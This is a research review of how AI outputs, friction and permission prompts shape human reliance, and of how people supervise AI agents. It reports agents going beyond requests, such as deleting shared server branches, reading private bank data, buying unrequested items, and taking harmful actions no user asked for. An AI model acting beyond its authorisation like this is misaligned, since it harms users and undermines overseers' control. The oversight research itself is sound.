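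### Warnings about limits and visual cues

A company could also explain a system's weaknesses before people start using it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 people in the UK, who judged an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, everyone saw a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that influenced it. One of five introductions showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could greatly change the AI's prediction.

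This introduction had small and inconsistent effects. It significantly changed people's ratings of individual predictions only in some comparisons, mainly with a group that had seen no examples, and it did not reliably affect their overall trust in the system. Trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because people were not told which predictions were right.

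Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people encountered mattered more than the introduction. Differences between the sets of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust in the predictions and the AI's measured performance, while the introductions added about 3%. But the AI's measured performance differed between sets, so this gap would vary even if everyone gave the same ratings. For the ratings themselves, the sets explained 6.4% of the variation and the introductions 5.4%. The experiment also measured trust, not whether anyone acted on a prediction, and everyone saw the same reliability score and map, so it can't show whether those visual cues helped.

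Other experiments have tested visual cues. The 2024 paper by Kim and colleagues describes one in which dot plots of the uncertainty in an AI's house valuations made people slow down and think more analytically. Spatharioti and colleagues found that colour-coding a language model's less certain claims helped people notice errors when comparing cars.

In a separate study, Helena Vasconcelos and another team gave 30 programmers AI-written code with parts highlighted. The programmers worked faster and made better-targeted edits when the highlights marked the parts they would probably need to change. Highlighting the parts to which the model had assigned a low probability did not help, perhaps because a model can assign a low probability to a variable's name even when the code is correct.

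### Do the older findings apply to language models?

Bansal's AI was a classifier that chose between fixed answers, and Vasconcelos's was simulated. Microsoft (2024), in guidance for designers, warned that generative AI complicates a problem that was already difficult with older systems. The 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues nevertheless showed that the main finding also holds for generative AI.

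Language models may make the problem worse in some ways. They produce a fluent case for almost any answer, whereas Bansal's highlighted words sometimes looked odd enough to make people suspicious. They also express confidence in prose, which readers misjudge. But they can also provide evidence that is easy to check, such as a link to the relevant passage or a test that runs the code. The maze experiments suggest that this should reduce overreliance more than a longer argument would.

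The experiments on language models used systems from 2023 and 2024 and deliberately included many wrong answers, so they are weaker evidence about today's models, which make fewer mistakes. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) still concludes from earlier research that explanations often have a negligible effect on overreliance. It proposes letting ordinary users inspect a model's internal representations, but most existing tools for this serve expert auditors. Ordinary users would benefit only if finding an error this way took less effort than doing the task themselves.

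The table compares the displays tested so far. "Not measured" means the experiment did not record whether people accepted right or wrong answers.

| Display | Effect on overreliance | Effect on underreliance | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation supporting the AI's answer | Usually increases it | Reduces it | Fairly strong: large experiments by Bansal and colleagues and Kim and colleagues (2025), with one exception on book reviews |
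| Explanation that makes errors easy to see | Reduces it on hard tasks | Not reported | Moderate: several experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, all with mazes |
| Case for a second answer when the AI is unsure | May reduce it | Unclear | Weak: less agreement with the AI, but no gain in accuracy |
| Links to accurate sources | Reduces it | May reduce it | Moderate: one large experiment, with real and relevant sources |
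| Contradictions in an explanation | Reduces it | Not tested | Weak: three questions, not randomised |
| First-person doubt | Reduces it | Little change overall | Moderate for total agreement, weaker for the split between right and wrong answers |
| Impersonal doubt | May reduce it | May increase it on the answers that carry it | Weak: no significant overall difference from answers without doubt |
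| Longer explanation | Not measured; increases confidence | Not measured | Moderate for confidence, indirect for reliance |
| Wording matched to the model's confidence | Not measured; improves readers' estimates | Not measured | Moderate for estimates, indirect for reliance |
| Advance warning about limits | Not measured; inconsistent effect on trust | Not measured | Weak: one experiment by Ventura and colleagues |
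| Highlighting of uncertain claims | Can reduce it | Unclear | Limited: depends on what the display highlights |

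## Interfaces that make people think before they accept

Links, highlights and confidence scores help only the people who pay attention to them, and most participants in the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues never clicked on a source. Cognitive forcing is meant to make people pay attention by changing the order or timing of the interaction. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors work through a checklist, take a "diagnostic time-out" or rule out an alternative before they settle on a diagnosis.

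Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They argued that people rarely study each explanation an AI gives and instead rely on a general impression of its competence when deciding whether to follow its suggestions, which saves effort but lets individual errors through.

### Answer first, wait or ask

Buçinca and her colleagues tested three forcing designs:

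- *Update*: the person answers alone, then sees the AI's suggestion and may change the answer.
- *Wait*: the person sees a message that the AI is processing the image, and the suggestion appears after 30 seconds.
- *On demand*: the person sees the suggestion only after clicking a button.

The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both, but in a quarter of the questions it named the wrong ingredient to replace. Some participants had no AI, and others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The table shows how well they identified the ingredient to replace.

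| Version | Right on all questions | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Immediate advice | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing cut overreliance by a quarter, and the three designs did not differ significantly from one another. But on the questions the AI got wrong, people with no AI did far better than people who used these designs, and forcing did not significantly improve accuracy across all questions.

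Forcing people to think before accepting the AI's answer raised their accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong. That alone should have raised their overall score by almost 5 points, but it rose by only 1, so their accuracy must have fallen by about 5 points on the questions where the AI was right. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was wrong one time in ten, forcing them to think first would lower their overall score by two or three points.

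Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave their worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. The evidence for this is mainly correlational. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted and liked a system less performed better with it, which could simply mean that sceptical people check more. On average, people found the forcing designs more complex than immediate advice, but did not rate them significantly lower on trust or on whether they would like to use them often.

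The benefits may also depend on a person's *need for cognition*, the trait of enjoying effortful thinking. The researchers split participants at the median score on a short questionnaire. Among those who enjoy such thinking, forcing reduced overreliance from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. But both groups got much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, so the evidence that forcing widens the gap between them is mixed. The people who enjoyed thinking were also the ones who liked and trusted the forcing designs less than immediate advice.

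### Doctors with a failing heart-sound aid

A person who answers before seeing the AI's answer still has to decide which one to believe. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied that decision in 48 physicians, counting 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's verdict before they listened. The other half listened and gave their own verdict, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs.

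The instructions said that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its verdicts so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and only two verdicts were possible, so 58% is also the share of the AI's verdicts that the physicians rejected. Those who judged before seeing the AI's verdict rejected 52%, while those who saw it first rejected 65%. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes in it.

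Physicians who judged before seeing the advice did not become significantly less accurate in their first verdicts over the four blocks. They could still classify the sounds about as well as before, but they gave up correct verdicts when the AI disagreed. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI, since their confidence in their first verdicts fell faster than their trust in the AI.

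A simple calculation shows why this explanation is plausible. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 75% of the time, believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes that their errors are unrelated. When the two disagree, the odds that the AI is right are then 0.96 × 0.25 to 0.04 × 0.75, or eight to one, so it makes sense for the doctor to defer. The doctor's mistake is believing the 96% figure, and listening more carefully to the heart sound doesn't correct that belief.

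The doctor would also find the decline hard to notice. On the same assumptions, the doctor and the AI would disagree on about 3 of the first ten recordings, 4 or 5 of the next ten, 5 of the third ten and 7 or 8 of the last. The early changes are small enough to be due to chance. Because nobody told the physicians which verdicts were right, they could not tell whether growing disagreement came from the AI's errors or their own.

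The trial gives only weak evidence that judging first did harm, and better evidence that it gave no protection. The gap between the groups varied significantly across the blocks, but a rough calculation for the last block alone gives a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. If judging first did do harm, it may have been by confronting physicians with one explicit contradiction after another.

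The figures would probably be different in a hospital. A real tool is unlikely to go from 90% accuracy to none within 40 cases, and a total failure lasting weeks would produce complaints and contradictory test results. A doctor can also examine the patient. But real faults may be subtler, affecting only one recording device or one group of patients, and doctors on a ward are busier than volunteers wearing headphones in a quiet room.

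The results may differ from those of the meal experiment because the errors were of a different kind. Someone who looks carefully at a plate can see the rice that the AI overlooked, but a physician who listens carefully to a faint heart murmur may still be unsure. Forcing should help most when people will recognise the error once they look, though the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this.

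Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers watch for malfunctions across many patients. First verdicts could help with this even if they do not help the doctor who gives them. If disagreement between doctors and the AI rose from 30% to 45%, a doctor with ten cases might not notice, but a hospital with 1,000 would see 450 disagreements instead of the usual 300. The hospital would then have reason to investigate whether the doctors or the AI had changed.

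### Added friction with language models

Language models allow other kinds of friction, because a designer can rewrite the answer itself. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three of these in a study of 400 people recruited online. Each person answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Everyone answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, so even the comparison group had a form of cognitive forcing.

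One group's advice ended with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it. Another group saw words highlighted in red if the model had given them a low probability. A third got an *implicit answer*, which gave the reasoning but left them to work out the conclusion. The table covers only cases where the person and the model disagreed at first. For the jars, it counts any movement towards the advice as following it.

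| Version of the advice | Logic: followed right advice | Logic: resisted wrong advice | Jars: followed helpful advice | Jars: resisted unhelpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% | 91% | 15% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 91% | 22% |
| With highlighting | 52% | 62% | 93% | 23% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 63% | 67% | 43% |

On the jars, the implicit answer clearly reduced overreliance but increased underreliance. People resisted unhelpful advice 28 percentage points more often but followed helpful advice 24 points less often, perhaps because finishing the calculation didn't seem worth the effort. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the implicit answer is better overall only when the advice is unhelpful in more than about 46% of disagreements. On the logic questions, highlighting and implicit answers made people significantly better at resisting wrong advice. People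 also followed right advice less often, but those decreases were not significant.

The disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice, and only on the logic questions. This is surprising for a sentence that chatbot makers can add for free, and there are reasons to doubt it. The result was one of twelve comparisons of that balance, with a *p*-value of 0.04, so it may be due to chance. The disclaimer did not make people's final answers significantly more accurate. Adding the word "Verify" to instructions had not helped the students in Skitka's flight simulator. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may stop noticing a disclaimer they see every day, whereas their participants saw it four times.

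Asking people questions about the AI's work has also given unclear results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people an AI's plan for a writing task and the draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained an error. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

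Overreliance was lowest among people who did the assumptions exercise, and the researchers conclude that this exercise reduced it most effectively. However, the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the what-if exercise, not with no exercise. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, associated the assumptions exercise with less accurate feedback than no exercise. The experiment therefore does not establish that either exercise is better than none.

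### Planting errors for checkers to find

Cognitive forcing doesn't change how rare errors are, and people are more likely to miss things that are rare. In earlier work by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, making people wait before responding did not remove this effect. To counter this effect, airport X-ray systems occasionally insert a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag, and the security officer immediately learns whether they caught it.

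Planting threat images makes threats less rare and measures how well the officers perform. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport caught 88% of the planted images. At many airports under EU rules, officers who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening. An organisation that reviews AI outputs could use the same method to estimate its reviewers' miss rate, which it otherwise cannot know because nobody records the errors that everyone missed.

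Planted errors also seem to improve detection of real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. When 50 displays with feedback were added, students found more of the Ts in the original 250, and false alarms did not increase. Whether the extra displays came in one batch or were scattered among the others made no clear difference. Later experiments suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone.

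In the signal detection example, 100 of 10,000 AI outputs are wrong, and an imaginary reviewer who aims to be right as often as possible misses 90 of them. Adding 1,000 planted errors would raise the share of wrong outputs to about 10%. That lowers the best threshold for rejecting an output, so the reviewer would miss only 54 of the 100 real errors. However, the reviewer would have 1,000 extra items to check and would wrongly reject about 180 correct outputs, up from about five.

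Planted errors largely avoid the loss of trust that Bainbridge expected from making a computer fail more often, as long as the reviewer learns straight away that the error was a test. The organisation must also make sure that nobody acts on a planted error the reviewer misses.

It is harder to make the planted errors resemble real ones. When Becker's students searched for two different letters, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared among the planted targets. Realism is difficult even at airports, where staff know what a gun looks like. Fifty-one security officers rated planted images and judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Officers may learn to spot the fakes, and the 88% would then overstate how many real weapons they catch.

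An AI developer can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. A reviewer trained on invented citations may get better at finding them but no better at noticing that a report leaves out an important risk. The experiments described here used visual search, so they are indirect evidence about people who check text or code.

### Evidence for and against a person's own hypothesis

Every design so far gives the person an answer to accept or reject, or at least an argument for one. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes dropping the recommendation. In this approach, called *evaluative AI*, the person suggests a hypothesis and the system supplies evidence for and against it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a skin cancer tool of this kind that shows which image features count for or against each possible diagnosis.

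The tool uses a measure called the *weight of evidence*. For a hypothesis *h* and a piece of evidence *e*, this is

log [ P(*e* given *h*) ÷ P(*e* given not *h*) ]

A feature's weight is positive if it supports the hypothesis and negative if it counts against it. Suppose an irregular border appears in 60% of melanomas and 20% of other lesions. Its weight is log 3, so seeing one triples the odds of melanoma. If an even colour is half as common in melanomas as in other lesions, its weight is log ½ and seeing it halves the odds. If the two features are independent within each group, their weights add up, and seeing both multiplies the odds by 1.5. A 10% chance of melanoma would become about 14%, and the doctor could see which feature raised it and which lowered it.

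In experiments by Le, Miller and colleagues (*Towards the New XAI*, 2024), people made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI with this approach than with recommendations or with explanations alone. Underreliance was slightly higher than with recommendations. The results are encouraging, but the team includes the person who proposed the idea.

Evaluative AI would address the one-sided advice seen in Anthropic's trial. It would not protect doctors from a faulty heart-sound aid, because a faulty model can produce wrong evidence as easily as a wrong verdict. It also takes more effort to use. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) recommends it for experts who have time to explore the options and must answer for their decisions, but acknowledges that people may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. Miller accepts that recommendations may work better where an organisation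 has to make many decisions.

### The cost in time and satisfaction

People's preference for easy answers gives developers a reason to remove friction. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) measured the downsides of removing it in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*. In their Microsoft Research experiment, 297 people each wrote two professional briefs with an AI's help. For the first brief, one group had to specify their goals and break the task into parts before the AI wrote a draft.

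Participants who went through the planning steps wrote better briefs, by 0.29 standard deviations, a small effect. But they took 27.8 minutes on average, compared with 16.4 for the other group. They also rated the AI as less helpful, felt less in control and reported more mental effort. The planning steps were meant to improve the writing, not to catch the AI's mistakes, so the experiment is better evidence of the drawbacks of such steps than of their value for safety.

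A company that tested these two versions on speed and user satisfaction would choose the one that produced worse briefs. All three of Bo's changes to GPT-4o's advice also made people rate it less helpful, and Buçinca and colleagues expected users to resist forcing designs. None of these experiments shows that a developer has removed a safeguard for this reason, but the incentive is clear, because users notice the extra minutes immediately and may never learn about an error they would have caught by spending them.

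Friction may not need to be permanent. In Kewenig and colleagues' experiment, everyone wrote the second brief without the planning steps. Those who had used the steps earlier still wrote slightly better briefs and took about as long as the others (10.8 versus 10.6 minutes). Both tasks took place in one session, so the habit may not last.

Friction also need not apply to every answer. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using it only where a model predicts it will improve the decision. A 30-second wait before each of 200 answers would take 100 minutes. In Bansal's experiment, delaying only the less confident half of the AI's answers would have halved the waiting time and still delayed seven of its eight errors. This depends on the AI's confidence being informative, and the 96% accuracy advertised to the physicians with the failing aid was not.

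Whether these interfaces get used also depends on the buyer. A hospital that bears the cost of a missed diagnosis can insist that its supplier make staff record their own verdict before they see the AI's, and can pay for the minutes this takes. But someone using a free chatbot at home can switch to one that answers straight away.

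## Approving and supervising AI agents

A chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an AI agent takes actions itself. The usual safeguard is the *permission prompt*, a message that shows the agent's next action and waits for the user to allow or refuse it. A user who clicks carelessly can let the agent delete a file or send an email.

Agents work faster than people can read. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code. A typical session had about four turns, each made up of a user's instruction and the agent's work on it. On average, each instruction led to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Reading 2,400 words takes about ten minutes, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a median turn of about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted over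 45 minutes.

Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A user can therefore know what they asked for without knowing which files the agent is about to change.

### One session from the overseer's side

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code, and it can exist on the user's computer, on a server shared with colleagues, or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the local copies. The table shows where the user's attention matters in a session like this.

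| Point in the session | What the user sees | What the user has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Their own instruction | Whether "old" and "clean up" could cover more than they mean |
| Plan | A short list of steps | Whether it includes the shared server, and which steps nobody can undo |
| Permission prompt | A command | What the command will change, and for whom |
| Work between prompts | A fast-moving record of actions | Whether the agent has left the task, and whether to interrupt |
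| Obstacle | An error and a new approach | Whether the new approach still fits the request |
| Offer not to ask again | A button | What else the permission will allow later |
| Final report | A summary | Whether it matches what the agent did |

Permission prompts often leave out what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script called "setup.py". The request looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that sometimes even a full description of the action would not be enough. An upload may be harmless or a serious leak, depending on what the agent put in the file ten steps earlier.

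### Why people stop reading warnings

People respond less to something they have seen many times, an effect called *habituation*. In 2015 Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, but it dropped less when the warning's appearance kept changing.

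People still heed some warnings despite habituation. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed over 25 million warnings in the web browsers Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and fake websites. They clicked through more of the warnings about a site's security certificate, which often result from a harmless error by the site's owner. The rate for these was 70% in Chrome and 33% in Firefox. Firefox's rate may have been lower because it saved users' exceptions, so they saw fewer repeat warnings.

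People can also click through a new warning because it looks like one they already know. Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell varied a consent dialog shown to about 80,000 computer users and reported in 2010 that people accepted it more readily when it resembled a software licence agreement. An agent's permission prompts may have the same problem because they look much alike, whatever command they contain.

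Doctors have a similar problem with prescribing software, which warns them about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. But in 2014, Karen Nanji and colleagues judged that just over half of the overrides they examined were appropriate.

In 2017 Jessica Ancker and colleagues used the records of 112 primary-care clinicians to test whether clinicians ignore alerts because they become habituated to them or because they receive too many at once. Acceptance of a new reminder did not decline over time after its introduction, which is evidence against simple habituation. But with each additional reminder in a consultation, the likelihood of acceptance fell by 30%. Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats for the same patient. These correlations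 may partly reflect complicated patients, who generate more reminders and leave less time to deal with them. Still, they suggest that removing uninformative prompts would help more than changing how prompts look.

### How often users approve

Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post gave the figure as 93%. Many users had also set up Claude Code to show fewer prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them, and 48% of active command-line users had written standing rules that let the agent run practically any code.

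Experienced users give AI agents more freedom. Anthropic reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%. The company interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching for problems and intervening when they occur.

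The figures are consistent with that interpretation but do not establish it. They compare users with different amounts of experience, and people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session. Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so more interruptions do not necessarily mean more supervision. Most interruptions also had little to do with danger. In 32% of them the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in some others the user already had what they needed.

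### Careless users or a reliable agent?

A 97% approval rate does not show whether anyone is checking. Suppose an agent asks for permission 10,000 times and 20 of the actions are dangerous. A careful user and a careless user might both approve 97% of the requests, but the careful user might refuse 18 of the dangerous actions and 282 others that seem unhelpful, while the careless user might refuse 3 of the dangerous ones and 297 others.

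Researchers can tell these users apart by planting a dangerous command and seeing who refuses it. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

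This is strong evidence that people approve dangerous commands without noticing or caring, at least when the code isn't theirs. The testers had no project to lose, and a professional working on a company's live database would probably be more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% may have causes other than fatigue. For example, testers who click quickly get through more prompts and may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic used the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison.

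Data from real sessions are harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own approval method, and those who approved each step by hand may have been doing riskier jobs. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, these rates also don't measure how often harm occurred in ordinary use.

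The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code asked them to approve, so they were evidently willing to disagree with the agent about things they understood and cared about. This doesn't prove that they review plans well, because a user can reject a plan over taste, and nobody planted dangerous steps in the plans to see whether users would catch them.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A developer shouldn't treat it as a preference without further evidence. A company could gather that evidence by recording whether users refuse risky commands more often than routine ones, and whether they spend longer on complicated ones. It could also ask users later which approvals they regret.

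### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents' current design obstructs oversight, and that long use then erodes the abilities oversight requires. They consider this a more fundamental problem than too many prompts.

The design argument is that the user, who is also the overseer, cannot easily find the information needed to oversee the agent. It is spread across the agent's plans, reasoning, tool calls and results, some of which change or disappear during the run. Interfaces show the agent's actions in the order they happen, but a person may need a different order or level of detail to make a decision.

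The argument about erosion applies Bainbridge's point about fading skills to the use of AI agents. Someone who delegates work to an agent gets less practice at gathering evidence, weighing alternatives and spotting what looks wrong. Mitchell and colleagues add that training agents on tired users' approvals could make this worse by teaching the agents to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that give users even less reason to look closely.

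One objection is that people will adapt to overseeing agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to evaluate, whereas people overseeing an agent must decide whether to authorize its actions while a plan is already under way. They also cite self-reports of lost attention and a small body of research on brain activity. The difference between searching and acting is real, but it doesn't show that people cannot adapt. Supporting the claim that overseeing agents damages the overseer would also take long-term studies of people who do it, and the best evidence so far comes from people who used AI to help with their own work.

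### Skills that fade and skills that never form

Some of that evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the usual measure of their skill is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported what happened to this rate at four Polish centres after the centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the details.

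The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

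The measure matters to patients and the fall is large, but the study was not randomised. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, especially if doctors used the AI for certain kinds of case. Season and other changes at the centres may also have contributed. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but adjustment cannot replace a comparison group of similar doctors who never received the tool. Three months is too short to show whether the decline continues, stops or reverses.

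Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment to test whether people learn a new skill less well when AI helps them. The 52 participants were programmers, more than half with at least seven years' experience. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library they had not used before. Half could use a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on reading code, finding errors in it and understanding the concepts.

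The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some of them spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. Scores seemed to depend on how people used the AI. Those who asked it conceptual questions, or made sure they understood the code it wrote, averaged 65% or more, while those who handed it the work or relied on it to fix errors averaged below 40%. But the researchers identified six such patterns among only about 26 people. Participants also chose their own way of working, so curious programmers may have both asked better questions and learned more.

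The experiment is better evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study, but it tested learning in a single session, not the loss of an established skill. Participants had instructions to work as fast as they could, and they used a chat assistant instead of an agent. The quiz covered finding errors, but nobody tested whether people with low scores later missed more errors in an AI's code. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, but they too had chosen whether to ask.

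There is also some evidence that expertise helps people direct an agent. In Anthropic's data, sessions that ran into trouble ended in verified success 15% of the time when the user seemed to be an expert and 4% when the user seemed to be a novice. Claude made these ratings from transcripts, and one sign of expertise was correcting the agent, so the ratings and the outcomes are not fully independent. If the relationship is real, a programmer who never learns a library will be worse at correcting an agent that misuses it.

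### Proposals for keeping overseers capable

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to how agents are designed and how organisations use them. They collected these ideas from earlier research, added a few of their own, and did not test them. The table compares the ideas with the available evidence.

| Proposal | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Add friction at important moments | Record one's own view first; answer "what evidence would change your mind?" | Mixed: answering first reduced overreliance in the meal experiment but did not protect doctors from a faulty heart-sound aid |
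| Choose what needs approval | Set limits within which the agent can act freely; review related changes together | Little: one experiment on standing rules, with poor results |
| Monitor the overseer | Plant known errors; track review times and refusals | Planted targets improve visual search; no trial with agents |
| Train the overseer | Do some of the work without AI; learn which errors to expect | Training on automation bias reduced students' commission errors but not their omission errors |
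| Limit the workload | Breaks, shared shifts, rotation between tasks | Indirect: experiments on vigilance and on returning tasks to people |
| Change the role | Choose competent overseers who don't gain from approval; drop targets for output | Mostly untested; experiments on accountability disagree |

Some of the evidence for rotation comes from a 1996 flight-simulation experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy. People who temporarily did an automated task manually were better at detecting the automation's failures afterwards. This supports Bainbridge's proposal that operators take manual control during every shift. A software firm could similarly have engineers regularly write and debug code without an agent, though the benefit may not carry over from watching gauges to reading code.

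Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of monitoring overseers. An employer who records review times can use them to judge staff, and staff who know this can leave a prompt open for 30 seconds without reading it. It is harder to catch a planted error without reading, so planted errors measure attention better.

### Alternatives to approving every step

Users can instead set rules before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were needed for the user's requests and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

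One group approved or refused each of the agent's actions. For the second group, an AI model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private data.

| | Approve every action | Automated review first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
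| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and they usually approved the action when prompted. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, users had approved 133 by hand. People who wrote their own rules felt no less in control than the other groups.

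The shortfall compared with approving every action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the shortfall compared with automated review did not. Yan added people to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them. The definition of an unrequested action is more debatable, because even among people who approved every step, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have been glad of the help. The experiment doesn't explain why people with rules said yes more often. Perhaps setting rules made them feel they had already taken care of safety.

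"Never" rules would have worked better where a blanket ban was suitable. Every attempt to read private data in the simulation was unrequested, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without hindering the task. Only 10 of 35 people chose one. A rule about spending is harder to set, because the same person may want to pay for a taxi but not a lounge pass. Yan suggests that the software could learn narrower rules from repeated decisions and ask the user to confirm them.

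Another option is to ask only about actions that nobody can undo. These prompts would be rare, since Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible in a sample of nearly a million by agents using Claude. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a reviewer who tires to show that users could even catch more dangerous actions with fewer prompts. If fatigue caused the whole decline in the experiment with paid testers, users would catch 17% of dangerous commands when they had seen few prompts, but 5% late in a long session. A filter that showed users 90% of the dangerous commands and few others would then raise the share caught from 5% to about 15%.

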